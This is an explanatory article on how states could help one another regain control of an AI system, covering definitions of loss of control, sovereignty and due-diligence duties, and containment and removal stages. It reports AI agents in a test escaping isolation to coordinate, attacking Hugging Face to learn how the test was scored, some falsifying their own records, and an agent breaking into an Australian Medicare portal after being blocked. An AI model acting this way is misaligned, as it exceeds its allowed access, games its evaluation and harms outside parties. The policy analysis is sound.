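# Cross-border technical assistance to regain control of an AI system: duties, consent, sovereignty and liability

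## Which states are involved when control of an AI system is lost

Cross-border technical assistance to regain control of an AI system is help that one state, or a company based there, gives to another state that cannot stop a system running on its territory. The help may consist of experts, software, computing power or inside knowledge of the model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. The company that built a model, the computers that run it and the people it harms can therefore easily be in different countries, and the people best able to stop it may be in yet another.

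### Misalignment and loss of control

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include goals that conflict with what users or society at large want. A misaligned system can still be under control, as when an operator sees it deleting the wrong files and switches it off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, argue that a simple malfunction could lead to loss of control even in a system with no misaligned aims.

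Here, loss of control means, following Bengio and colleagues, that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition of their report spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. Stix and colleagues noticed that the older phrase left it unclear whether cases in which recovery is very hard but still possible count. The 2026 definition includes these cases, which are the only ones where outside help can be useful after control is lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the same distinction for planning. It calls for a response plan where recovery is extremely costly, but where recovery is impossible, the only remedy is to harden infrastructure beforehand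 to prevent the incident.

RAND, an American research institute, uses a broader definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition applies regardless of how hard it is to recover the system. Suppose a system ignores its operator and shuts down a hospital's intensive-care monitors for ten minutes, until a technician unplugs the server. RAND's definition could cover that event, but the 2026 report's could not, because the system was easy to recover.

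Other definitions are broader still. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that definition, Stix and colleagues say, loss of control has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding system wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) notes that a bill introduced by two US senators in September 2025 would include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control by whether "the human operator" can still prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome.

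The difference between the operator's control and anyone's control matters a good deal for assistance. If a foreign team could stop a runaway system in an afternoon at little expense, control is not lost in the strict sense, even if the local operator can do nothing. States will therefore often need to call for help before loss of control as the 2026 report defines it. A treaty that used the strict definition as its trigger would make states wait until recovery had become extremely costly. A loose trigger also has problems. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions encourage false alarms, and after a few of those a foreign government may stop responding. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold anywhere for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

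Stix and colleagues try to avoid this problem by grading events. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. From these they derived a scale with three levels, which are "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction). Assistance is mainly relevant to the bounded range, which starts at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The scale is a rough guide at best, because they used a single cost estimate for both the severity of an event and the difficulty of stopping it, so it cannot separate a short disaster from a milder one that lasts longer. A loss that the United States would absorb could also be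 a national emergency in a small country.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, finds "weak plausibility" for the scenarios and gives this as a reason to keep monitoring. In November, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* referred to rogue agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. Such an intrusion is not loss of control in the strict sense as long as the developer can still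 shut the agents down without intolerable expense or disruption, but it shows that a system can do harm well outside the organisation that runs it.

### Four states and one system

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A has trained a general-purpose model, and copies of it are running in a data centre in State B whose operator cannot stop them. The copies disrupt hospitals in State C. State D has experts and tools that B lacks. Regaining control is possible but would be extremely disruptive. B could cut the power to the whole data centre, but this would also shut down services its own population relies on, and it might not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

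| State | Role | What it can contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home state | Authority over the developer, which knows the model best | Authority over the computers in B |
| B | Host state, and usually the requesting state | Authority over the data centre and its operator | Experts and tools |
| C | Affected state | Evidence of the harm | Authority over both the developer and the computers |
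| D | Assisting state | Experts and tools | Access to the computers, unless B consents |

One state may hold several of these roles. If the company runs the model in its own data centre at home, A is also the host state. If the copies disrupt hospitals in B as well, B is also an affected state. A and D are the most likely to be the same state, because the developer's engineers know the model and its safeguards best, and a request for help would probably go to them first. This would be awkward for A, which would be offering to repair damage for which C may later want to blame it. Many states can also share a role, for example if copies run in five countries and cause harm in thirty.

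States' roles can change during an incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario, written to test the US government's readiness, in which a company's safety staff fear that their model will soon hack its way out of the research environment and copy itself to a remote data centre. If that data centre is abroad, the country it is in becomes a host state as soon as the model copies itself there, possibly before that country's government has heard of the model.

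### Sovereignty, jurisdiction and responsibility

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory. It covers the data centre in B regardless of who owns the building, the chips or the model, so officials from A, C or D need B's permission to work there. Governments disagree about how far this rule applies to commands sent from abroad. The main considerations are what the commands do inside B and whether they usurp a function of its government.

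Jurisdiction is the legal power to make rules, decide cases and enforce the result. A can make rules about what its company does abroad, but it normally may not enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A can therefore order the developer to give B its technical documents, and fine the developer for refusing, but A cannot send police into B to seize the servers.

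The ban on intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. The International Court of Justice made coercion central to the rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Offering B help is not intervention, even if the offer is unwelcome, but threatening force to make B admit D's team would be. Lawyers disagree about many of the cases in between, such as heavy economic pressure.

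A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Customary law comes from a general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required, and it binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A non-binding norm is a political commitment. A government that ignores one may lose trust and goodwill, but it does not break the law and cannot be taken to court for it.

State responsibility arises when conduct attributable to a state breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the breach and make full reparation. A private company's conduct is ordinarily not attributable to its government, so C could not hold A responsible merely because the developer is established there. C would have to show that A failed in a duty of its own, such as due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other states from its territory.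 Liability is an obligation to pay for damage, and it can exist even where nobody has broken the law. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, for example, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. With AI, the facts behind a claim may also be hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues point out that when several AI agents interact, it can be difficult to work out when and how a failure occurred.

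### Assistance and unilateral action

Gruetzemacher observes that an incident may begin in one state while the system entrenches itself worldwide, and that dealing with it will then require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The legal difference between the two is whether the other states consent.

Assistance is help given with the valid consent of the state on whose territory it takes effect, and action without that consent is unilateral. If an engineer in D logs in to the data centre in B and deletes the running copies, she is assisting B if its government agreed and acting unilaterally if it did not, even if she wants to save patients in C. Whether she acted lawfully is a separate question. International law recognises a few grounds that may excuse action without consent, including necessity, a narrow defence for cases where a breach is the only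 way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Consent also has limits. If B agreed that D's team could isolate the machines (containment), the team may not also copy the model weights to study at home. The scope of consent therefore needs checking at each stage of recovery, from confirming what is happening to removing the last copy.

Police cooperation can look like technical assistance because both can involve foreign specialists examining servers, but its purpose is to investigate crimes and bring suspects to court. Under the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, C could ask B to preserve the data centre's logs quickly and later hand them over. The logs might help a recovery team, but a request for evidence gives C no right to have the system stopped. Investigation and recovery may even conflict, because investigators want to keep the machines as they are and a recovery team may need to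 wipe them.

Inspection for treaty compliance also differs from assistance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites under agreements that the inspected state accepted in advance. They check the state's compliance and report their findings to the agency. An assistance team works for the state that requested it and tries to fix a problem. A host state has good reason to keep out a team it suspects of covert inspection, so the mission's mandate needs to specify what the team may record and whom it may tell.

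### What law exists for this situation

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force appears to govern help to a state that has lost control of an AI system. States have produced many texts on AI, several of them in the second half of 2026, and some come close to covering such help.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties undertake to cooperate and exchange information, but it contains no procedure for emergency help. Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to set up an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai. Such a body could become a place to arrange assistance, but its members would not have to send or admit experts unless they had specifically agreed to do so.

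The closest political text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. The Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026); the text acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories undertook to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The commitment on joint action is weaker, as the signatories will only study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

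*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies that signed also promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, and that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. In the hypothetical, such a mechanism would help B only if it worked on copies outside the company's computers. Limited participation is a further weakness. BetaKit counted six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, with the United States, China, Google and Meta absent.

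In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on their own dialogue about AI, or "super intelligence" in the American version (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) add a bilateral communication channel for incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents with its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Notification is useful, but it does not commit either side to help. The channel may also carry little information, because no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir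 un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two powers to take a long time.

Two other understandings from that autumn are less relevant here. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in mid-November, concerns the security of AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

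B and D would therefore have to rely on general international law and whatever they could agree at the time. Nuclear accidents have had an assistance convention since 1986, which sets out how a state requests help, who directs the foreign team and who bears the claims if something goes wrong. With an AI system out of control, B and D would have to negotiate those points while the hospitals in C were already in trouble.

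## What regaining control requires and where outsiders can help

The help State B needs changes as the emergency goes on. Gruetzemacher divides the work into detection, verification, response and recovery, an order that closely follows a standard American guide to computer-security incidents. Response has two steps. Containment stops the system from acting or spreading, and removal, which Gruetzemacher calls "threat neutralization", eliminates the copies that could restart.

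No single body has everything these stages require. The developer has the weights, the keys to its own services and the records of what the model did. The cloud operator, the company that runs the data centre, controls the power and the network connections. Governments can order either of them to act, but only within their own jurisdiction. Outside experts can diagnose the problem and reconstruct events from the traces left on computers (forensics), but they depend on others for data and access.

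| Stage | Who holds the means | Help that can come from abroad | Work that needs people on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer, cloud operator and victims (monitoring, logs) | Warnings, lists of suspicious accounts and addresses | Very little |
| Verification | Developer (records of the model's actions), victims (logs of the damage) | Comparing and analysing logs | Copying disks, reading data that the owner will not release |
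| Containment | Cloud operator (power, network), developer (access keys), government (legal orders) | Cancelling keys, closing accounts, blocking traffic | Cutting power or cables when nobody can trust the remote controls |
| Removal | Cloud operator, developer, anyone else with a copy | Search tools, software fixes, advice on what to delete | Wiping or replacing machines that are off the network |
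| Recovery | Cloud operator, software suppliers, the damaged services | Clean software, spare computing power | Repairing and testing equipment |

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best evidence of what responders need comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents, models with tools that let them carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own network. It linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the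 next day.

OpenAI then let in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's investigator, describes the attack as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test.

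This was help between private bodies. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but none of the parties mentioned one state assisting another in their accounts. Because OpenAI could still stop its agents, we can learn a good deal from the incident about what responders need, but less about a system that its developer can no longer reach. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, which he thought would be an international crisis. Two companies in that position might not have shared information so readily.

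### Detection and verification

The developer is usually best placed to notice that something is wrong, and Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

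Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). So in the hypothetical, State C might know of the attack before A or B. The victim may even be a government, as Australia said it was when an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal. Passing on a warning is technically easy, but someone must be there to receive it. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned channel between the United States and China would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

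Verification is harder, because the evidence may be split between organisations that do not know they are looking at the same event. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later it found Hugging Face access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the keys while dealing with its own intrusion, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) noticed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. The exchange took place remotely, and the same could happen across a border if each side knew whom to call and was willing to share its logs.

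The parties also had different evidence. Hugging Face had its platform's logs and part of the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. (Between states, retrieving logs from a machine abroad would raise the question of consent.) Hugging Face used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. It could see what the agents had done but had to infer why, and it concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A response team that misjudges the agents' goal may guard the wrong target.

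OpenAI could see the most, because it had the weights, the transcripts and its own infrastructure, although at first it did not know what its agents had done at Hugging Face. The outside investigators saw only what OpenAI gave them. They spent six days at its offices over three visits and began with about 285 transcripts. They reported gaps in these, and OpenAI provided a much larger set for the last visit. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and events after 13 July were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was lost, except where the report notes it.

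The records were digital, so the work was presumably done at OpenAI's offices to keep them confidential. A state-to-state mission may also need people on site because the owner will not let the data leave the building. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A foreign government would have to negotiate that access, including any access to the weights.

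Responders also need AI tools of their own. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack code. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Running it on its own computers, Hugging Face did in hours what it says would usually take days, and the stolen keys stayed inside the company. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* identifies the model's developer as Z.AI, a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not need permission from Z.AI or Beijing to use the model to analyse an attack by American models.

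METR ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cyber restrictions. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A foreign developer could give B this kind of help within minutes, without sending anyone, though B might have to send sensitive data abroad to use it. B would also need to check the results, since METR's AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

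### Containment

In the hypothetical, the operator of B's data centre can stop the copies there most quickly by cutting the power or the network connection, and B's government can order it to do so. State A can order the developer to cancel access keys and close accounts, which helps if the copies still depend on the developer's services. Some governments already expect developers to have such means. Chinese guidelines of May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times.

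Hugging Face had contained the attack on its own systems without OpenAI's help and begun forensic work by the time the two teams were in contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public post. But Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source, and on 19 July agents were still breaking into further parts of OpenAI's network. Only OpenAI could end the test runs and lock down the weights, which it began to do on 20 July. It is unclear how much Hugging Face's defences contributed to ending the attack. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and it did not know why so many had ended then.

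The kind of incident partly determines how drastic containment has to be. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial when a system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental when it results from how systems are connected or used, for example when many agents interact too fast for people to supervise. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. An adversarial system can adapt to what responders do, so Gruetzemacher recommends an escalating series of deliberate steps. Each step requires approval from a higher authority than the last and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

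Each kind of incident comes in three severity classes, according to how much disruption the response would justify.

| Class | Disruption justified | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic off-switches, isolation, checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system |
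| 1 | Significant limits on computing, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

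The classes roughly indicate whom B has to ask. In Class 0, the developer and the operator can probably manage with some specialist advice. Class 1 involves governments, because a single company cannot split a national network, and other governments may also have to act if there are copies in their countries. Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher would require extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level, and considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable because a false alarm would be so destructive. State D could supply evidence for such a decision but could hardly make it for B.

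The framework is preliminary and leaves out detection, verification and most of the international politics. Its lowest class is a little odd, because it includes events that a developer can trivially stop, which would not be loss of control under the definition Gruetzemacher adopts. Gruetzemacher accepts that accidental and adversarial loss of control can overlap, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Nobody planned the agents' cooperation, which suggests an accident, but many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some worked on ways to falsify their own records. If B cannot tell which kind it faces, it would be safer to assume an adversary, because a circuit breaker that resets too early lets the system start again.

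### Removal and recovery

Containment takes away the power, network or computers that a system needs, but it can leave the system intact. If the operator in B reconnects the data centre while the copies are still on its disks, they can run again, and the danger returns to nearly its earlier level. Gruetzemacher therefore puts removal before any relaxation of containment. After an accidental incident, it may be enough to disable whatever allowed the agents to coordinate, but an adversarial system may have hidden dormant copies on other machines and may try to deceive the people looking for them.

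OpenAI had a milder form of this problem. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, it took the compromised system offline and replaced it with a clean one the next day. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those exchanges. Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator rights with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's later response went much further. The company says responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began to rebuild the affected systems completely.

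B would need to know which files to delete, which accounts the system had created and where else it had been. The developer can explain much of this remotely. But once B has cut the data centre off from the network, engineers abroad cannot log in, so people in the building have to do the practical work. A visiting team from D would be most useful if the local staff lack the skills to do it.

Gruetzemacher also discusses a hypothetical form of help, first proposed by Vermeer of RAND, in which an AI system is built to find and destroy the runaway one. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. B would then be accepting a second system from a foreign government that it might be unable to control.

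Recovery can also involve software suppliers. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaws its agents had exploited, and the two companies tested the repairs together. In the hypothetical, the supplier could be in yet another country, and B's data centre might have to wait for that supplier before restarting safely. Gruetzemacher suggests that machines should first restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check that the threat is gone. OpenAI is similarly cautious and decides separately for each kind of work whether its models may resume.

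After a Class 1 or Class 2 incident, recovery must also include repairing the damage caused by containment. If B had to shut down part of its power grid, patients who depend on electrical equipment would be in danger even if every copy of the model were gone. B would then need generators, medicines and electricians as much as AI experts, and most of that help would have to be physically brought in.

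### Copied weights, published models and speed

Outsiders can help much less once someone, or the system itself, has copied the weights. A developer can cancel its keys and close its services, but a copy running on another company's computers may need neither. OpenAI could shut its research model down because the weights were on its own systems, and even there it took until 29 July to find and stop one further saved version from the same family. If copies are running in five countries, operators in all five have to act, and the problem may return if they miss a single copy. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The only sure ways Gruetzemacher identifies to remove a hidden adversary are to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and networks, and few governments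 would willingly do either.

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer has no keys to cancel and often no record of who is running it. State A may therefore be unable to help much with containment, even if it has full authority over the developer. Diagnosis is easier, because experts in D can study the published weights without asking A or the developer. If somebody has modified the model, those experts may still need the version running in B.

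The last difficulty is that outside help may arrive too late. Within three hours of the first message on the agents' message board, 53 agents had posted there. The break-in at Hugging Face took about three days, and OpenAI connected it to its own models a week after it ended. METR and Redwood agreed on the terms of their investigation on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack. The delay did less harm than it would have done in a rescue, because their job was to explain the incident. A foreign mission that has to negotiate its terms from scratch would probably arrive in time to help with removal and recovery, but too late for the first attempts at containment. Gruetzemacher adds that some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. B could likewise prepare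 by arranging emergency contacts at the main foreign developers and giving its own data-centre staff the tools and authority to act in the first hours.

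## The duty to warn other states and to stop harm at its source

Foreign experts can help in the early stages only if somebody warns their governments in time. The duty of due diligence, which grew out of disputes about smoke and sea mines, may require a state to give that warning and to take reasonable measures to stop the harm at its source. A state that makes the effort reasonably expected of it complies even if the harm still occurs.

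### Where the duty comes from

In the classic case, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitration tribunal in *Trail Smelter* held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the emissions.

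The duty to warn comes from *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, and it never established who had. But Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and the Court concluded that nobody could have laid a minefield there without Albania knowing. Albania therefore had a duty to announce the danger to shipping and to warn the approaching warships, and it had done neither. One ground for this was every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. (The Court also ruled against Britain for sweeping the mines afterwards, which is a question of acting without consent.)

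In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. States have never turned them into a treaty, though many lawyers regard the central duty of prevention as customary law. The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of disaster. The state where the activity takes place must authorise it in advance, have the risk assessed, inform the states likely to be affected and prepare for emergencies. If an emergency occurs, it must notify those states "without delay" and give them the relevant information it has.

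The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace deal most directly with computers but have the least legal force. A group of government experts agreed on the eleven norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. According to a follow-up report from 2021, a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks, and it may ask other governments or companies for help if it lacks the means. The report adds that telling a state about an attack from its territory does not in itself imply that the state is responsible.

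### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation or only a voluntary norm. Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway are among those that treat it as a legal obligation, and the African Union took a similar view in its 2024 common position. The United Kingdom accepts the norm but sees too little state practice to support a binding rule specific to cyberspace. New Zealand has said it is not yet convinced, and Israel has expressed similar doubts.

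Supporters reason that *Corfu Channel* stated a general principle, which covers new technology unless states agree to exempt it. Sceptics reply that states deliberately wrote "should" in 2015, and that a customary rule requires states to follow it because they consider themselves bound. Criminals route attacks through badly protected computers all over the world, so sceptics also worry that a binding duty could expose the countries where those computers are located to claims and countermeasures, or push governments to monitor private traffic.

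These objections are stronger against detailed obligations, such as a deadline for warnings, than against the basic rule. Few governments would openly claim a right to do nothing when they know that a machine on their territory is disabling foreign hospitals. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard of care is stringent. The opinion does not settle how due diligence applies to computers, but it suggests that the Court sees the principle as reaching well beyond early disputes over smelter pollution.

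### Applying the duty to an AI system

Under *Corfu Channel*, B's responsibility would depend on what B knew. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because a state controls its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence that left no reasonable doubt, since a foreign victim can hardly investigate for itself. Such evidence was available for a minefield within sight of the coastguard. Copies of a model in a data centre may look like any other customer's work, and B's operator may know about them long before B's government does. A private company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, would also count what a state should have known, but most of the experts rejected a general duty to search networks for harmful activity.

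State C can largely solve this problem by sending B the hospitals' logs and the addresses of the machines, because B can then no longer claim it didn't know. Until then, the rule may make a government that never asks its companies about incidents legally safer than one that does.

What B must do depends on its means. It can order the operator to isolate the machines. If it has no experts of its own, the law requires less of it than of a rich state. Cutting the power to the whole data centre is a harder question, because B would be harming its own population to protect C's. The more serious the harm in C, the more disruption B could reasonably have to accept. Warning C takes few resources, so a lack of them would rarely excuse a failure to warn.

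A's duties are less certain because the copies are running in B. But the Commission's articles also cover activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, and A has jurisdiction over the developer. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court assessed Serbia's duty to prevent the killings partly by Serbia's capacity to influence the people who carried them out, although it limited its reasoning to genocide. By analogy, A should at least make the developer cancel its access keys and explain the model to B. D has no comparable duty, because the danger does not come from its territory or its companies. Even if D's intelligence service discovers the copies first, these rules do not oblige it to tell anyone. Whether D must help is a separate question.

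The UN norm has a further gap because it covers only internationally wrongful acts, which are breaches of international law by a state or an international organisation. A system that runs on nobody's behalf cannot commit one, so the norm, read literally, would let B ignore the copies. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids a similar result for private hackers by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if the territorial state had carried it out itself. Disrupting C's hospitals would probably meet that test. *Corfu Channel* also helps close the gap, because the Court held Albania responsible without identifying who had laid the mines.

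It may be simpler to treat the system as a hazard, like the fumes from Trail, which nobody intended to harm Washington. The Commission's articles take this approach and do not require a wrongdoer. They do require harm through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission used to exclude effects such as those of monetary policy on other countries. Patient deaths caused by failed monitors are physical, but the harm reaches the patients through commands sent over a network, which the Commission was not considering in 2001. It would be even harder to treat the copying of statistics as a physical consequence.

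### An argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a broader duty that does not depend on knowing of a particular incident. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with states' duty to protect life. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but experts generally agree that the risk is above zero. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI development to reduce that risk.

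If this is right, a government could not use its ignorance as an excuse. A duty to regulate could well include making developers monitor their systems and report incidents, which would give the state the knowledge that *Corfu Channel* requires.

The legal basis is disputed, though. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea spoke only of a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law.

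A more serious objection is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and the patients in C are outside A's and B's. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must also deal with activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected that kind of reasoning when young people in Portugal sued 32 other countries over climate change. China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has long denied that its obligations under the treaty extend abroad. Under this argument, people in A therefore have a better claim against their own government than C does.

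### The Medicare breach of June 2026

We can test these rules on a fairly minor incident in Australia whose dates are known. Researchers use a website run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance, to look up statistics on health spending. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and left a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

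| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email |
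| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

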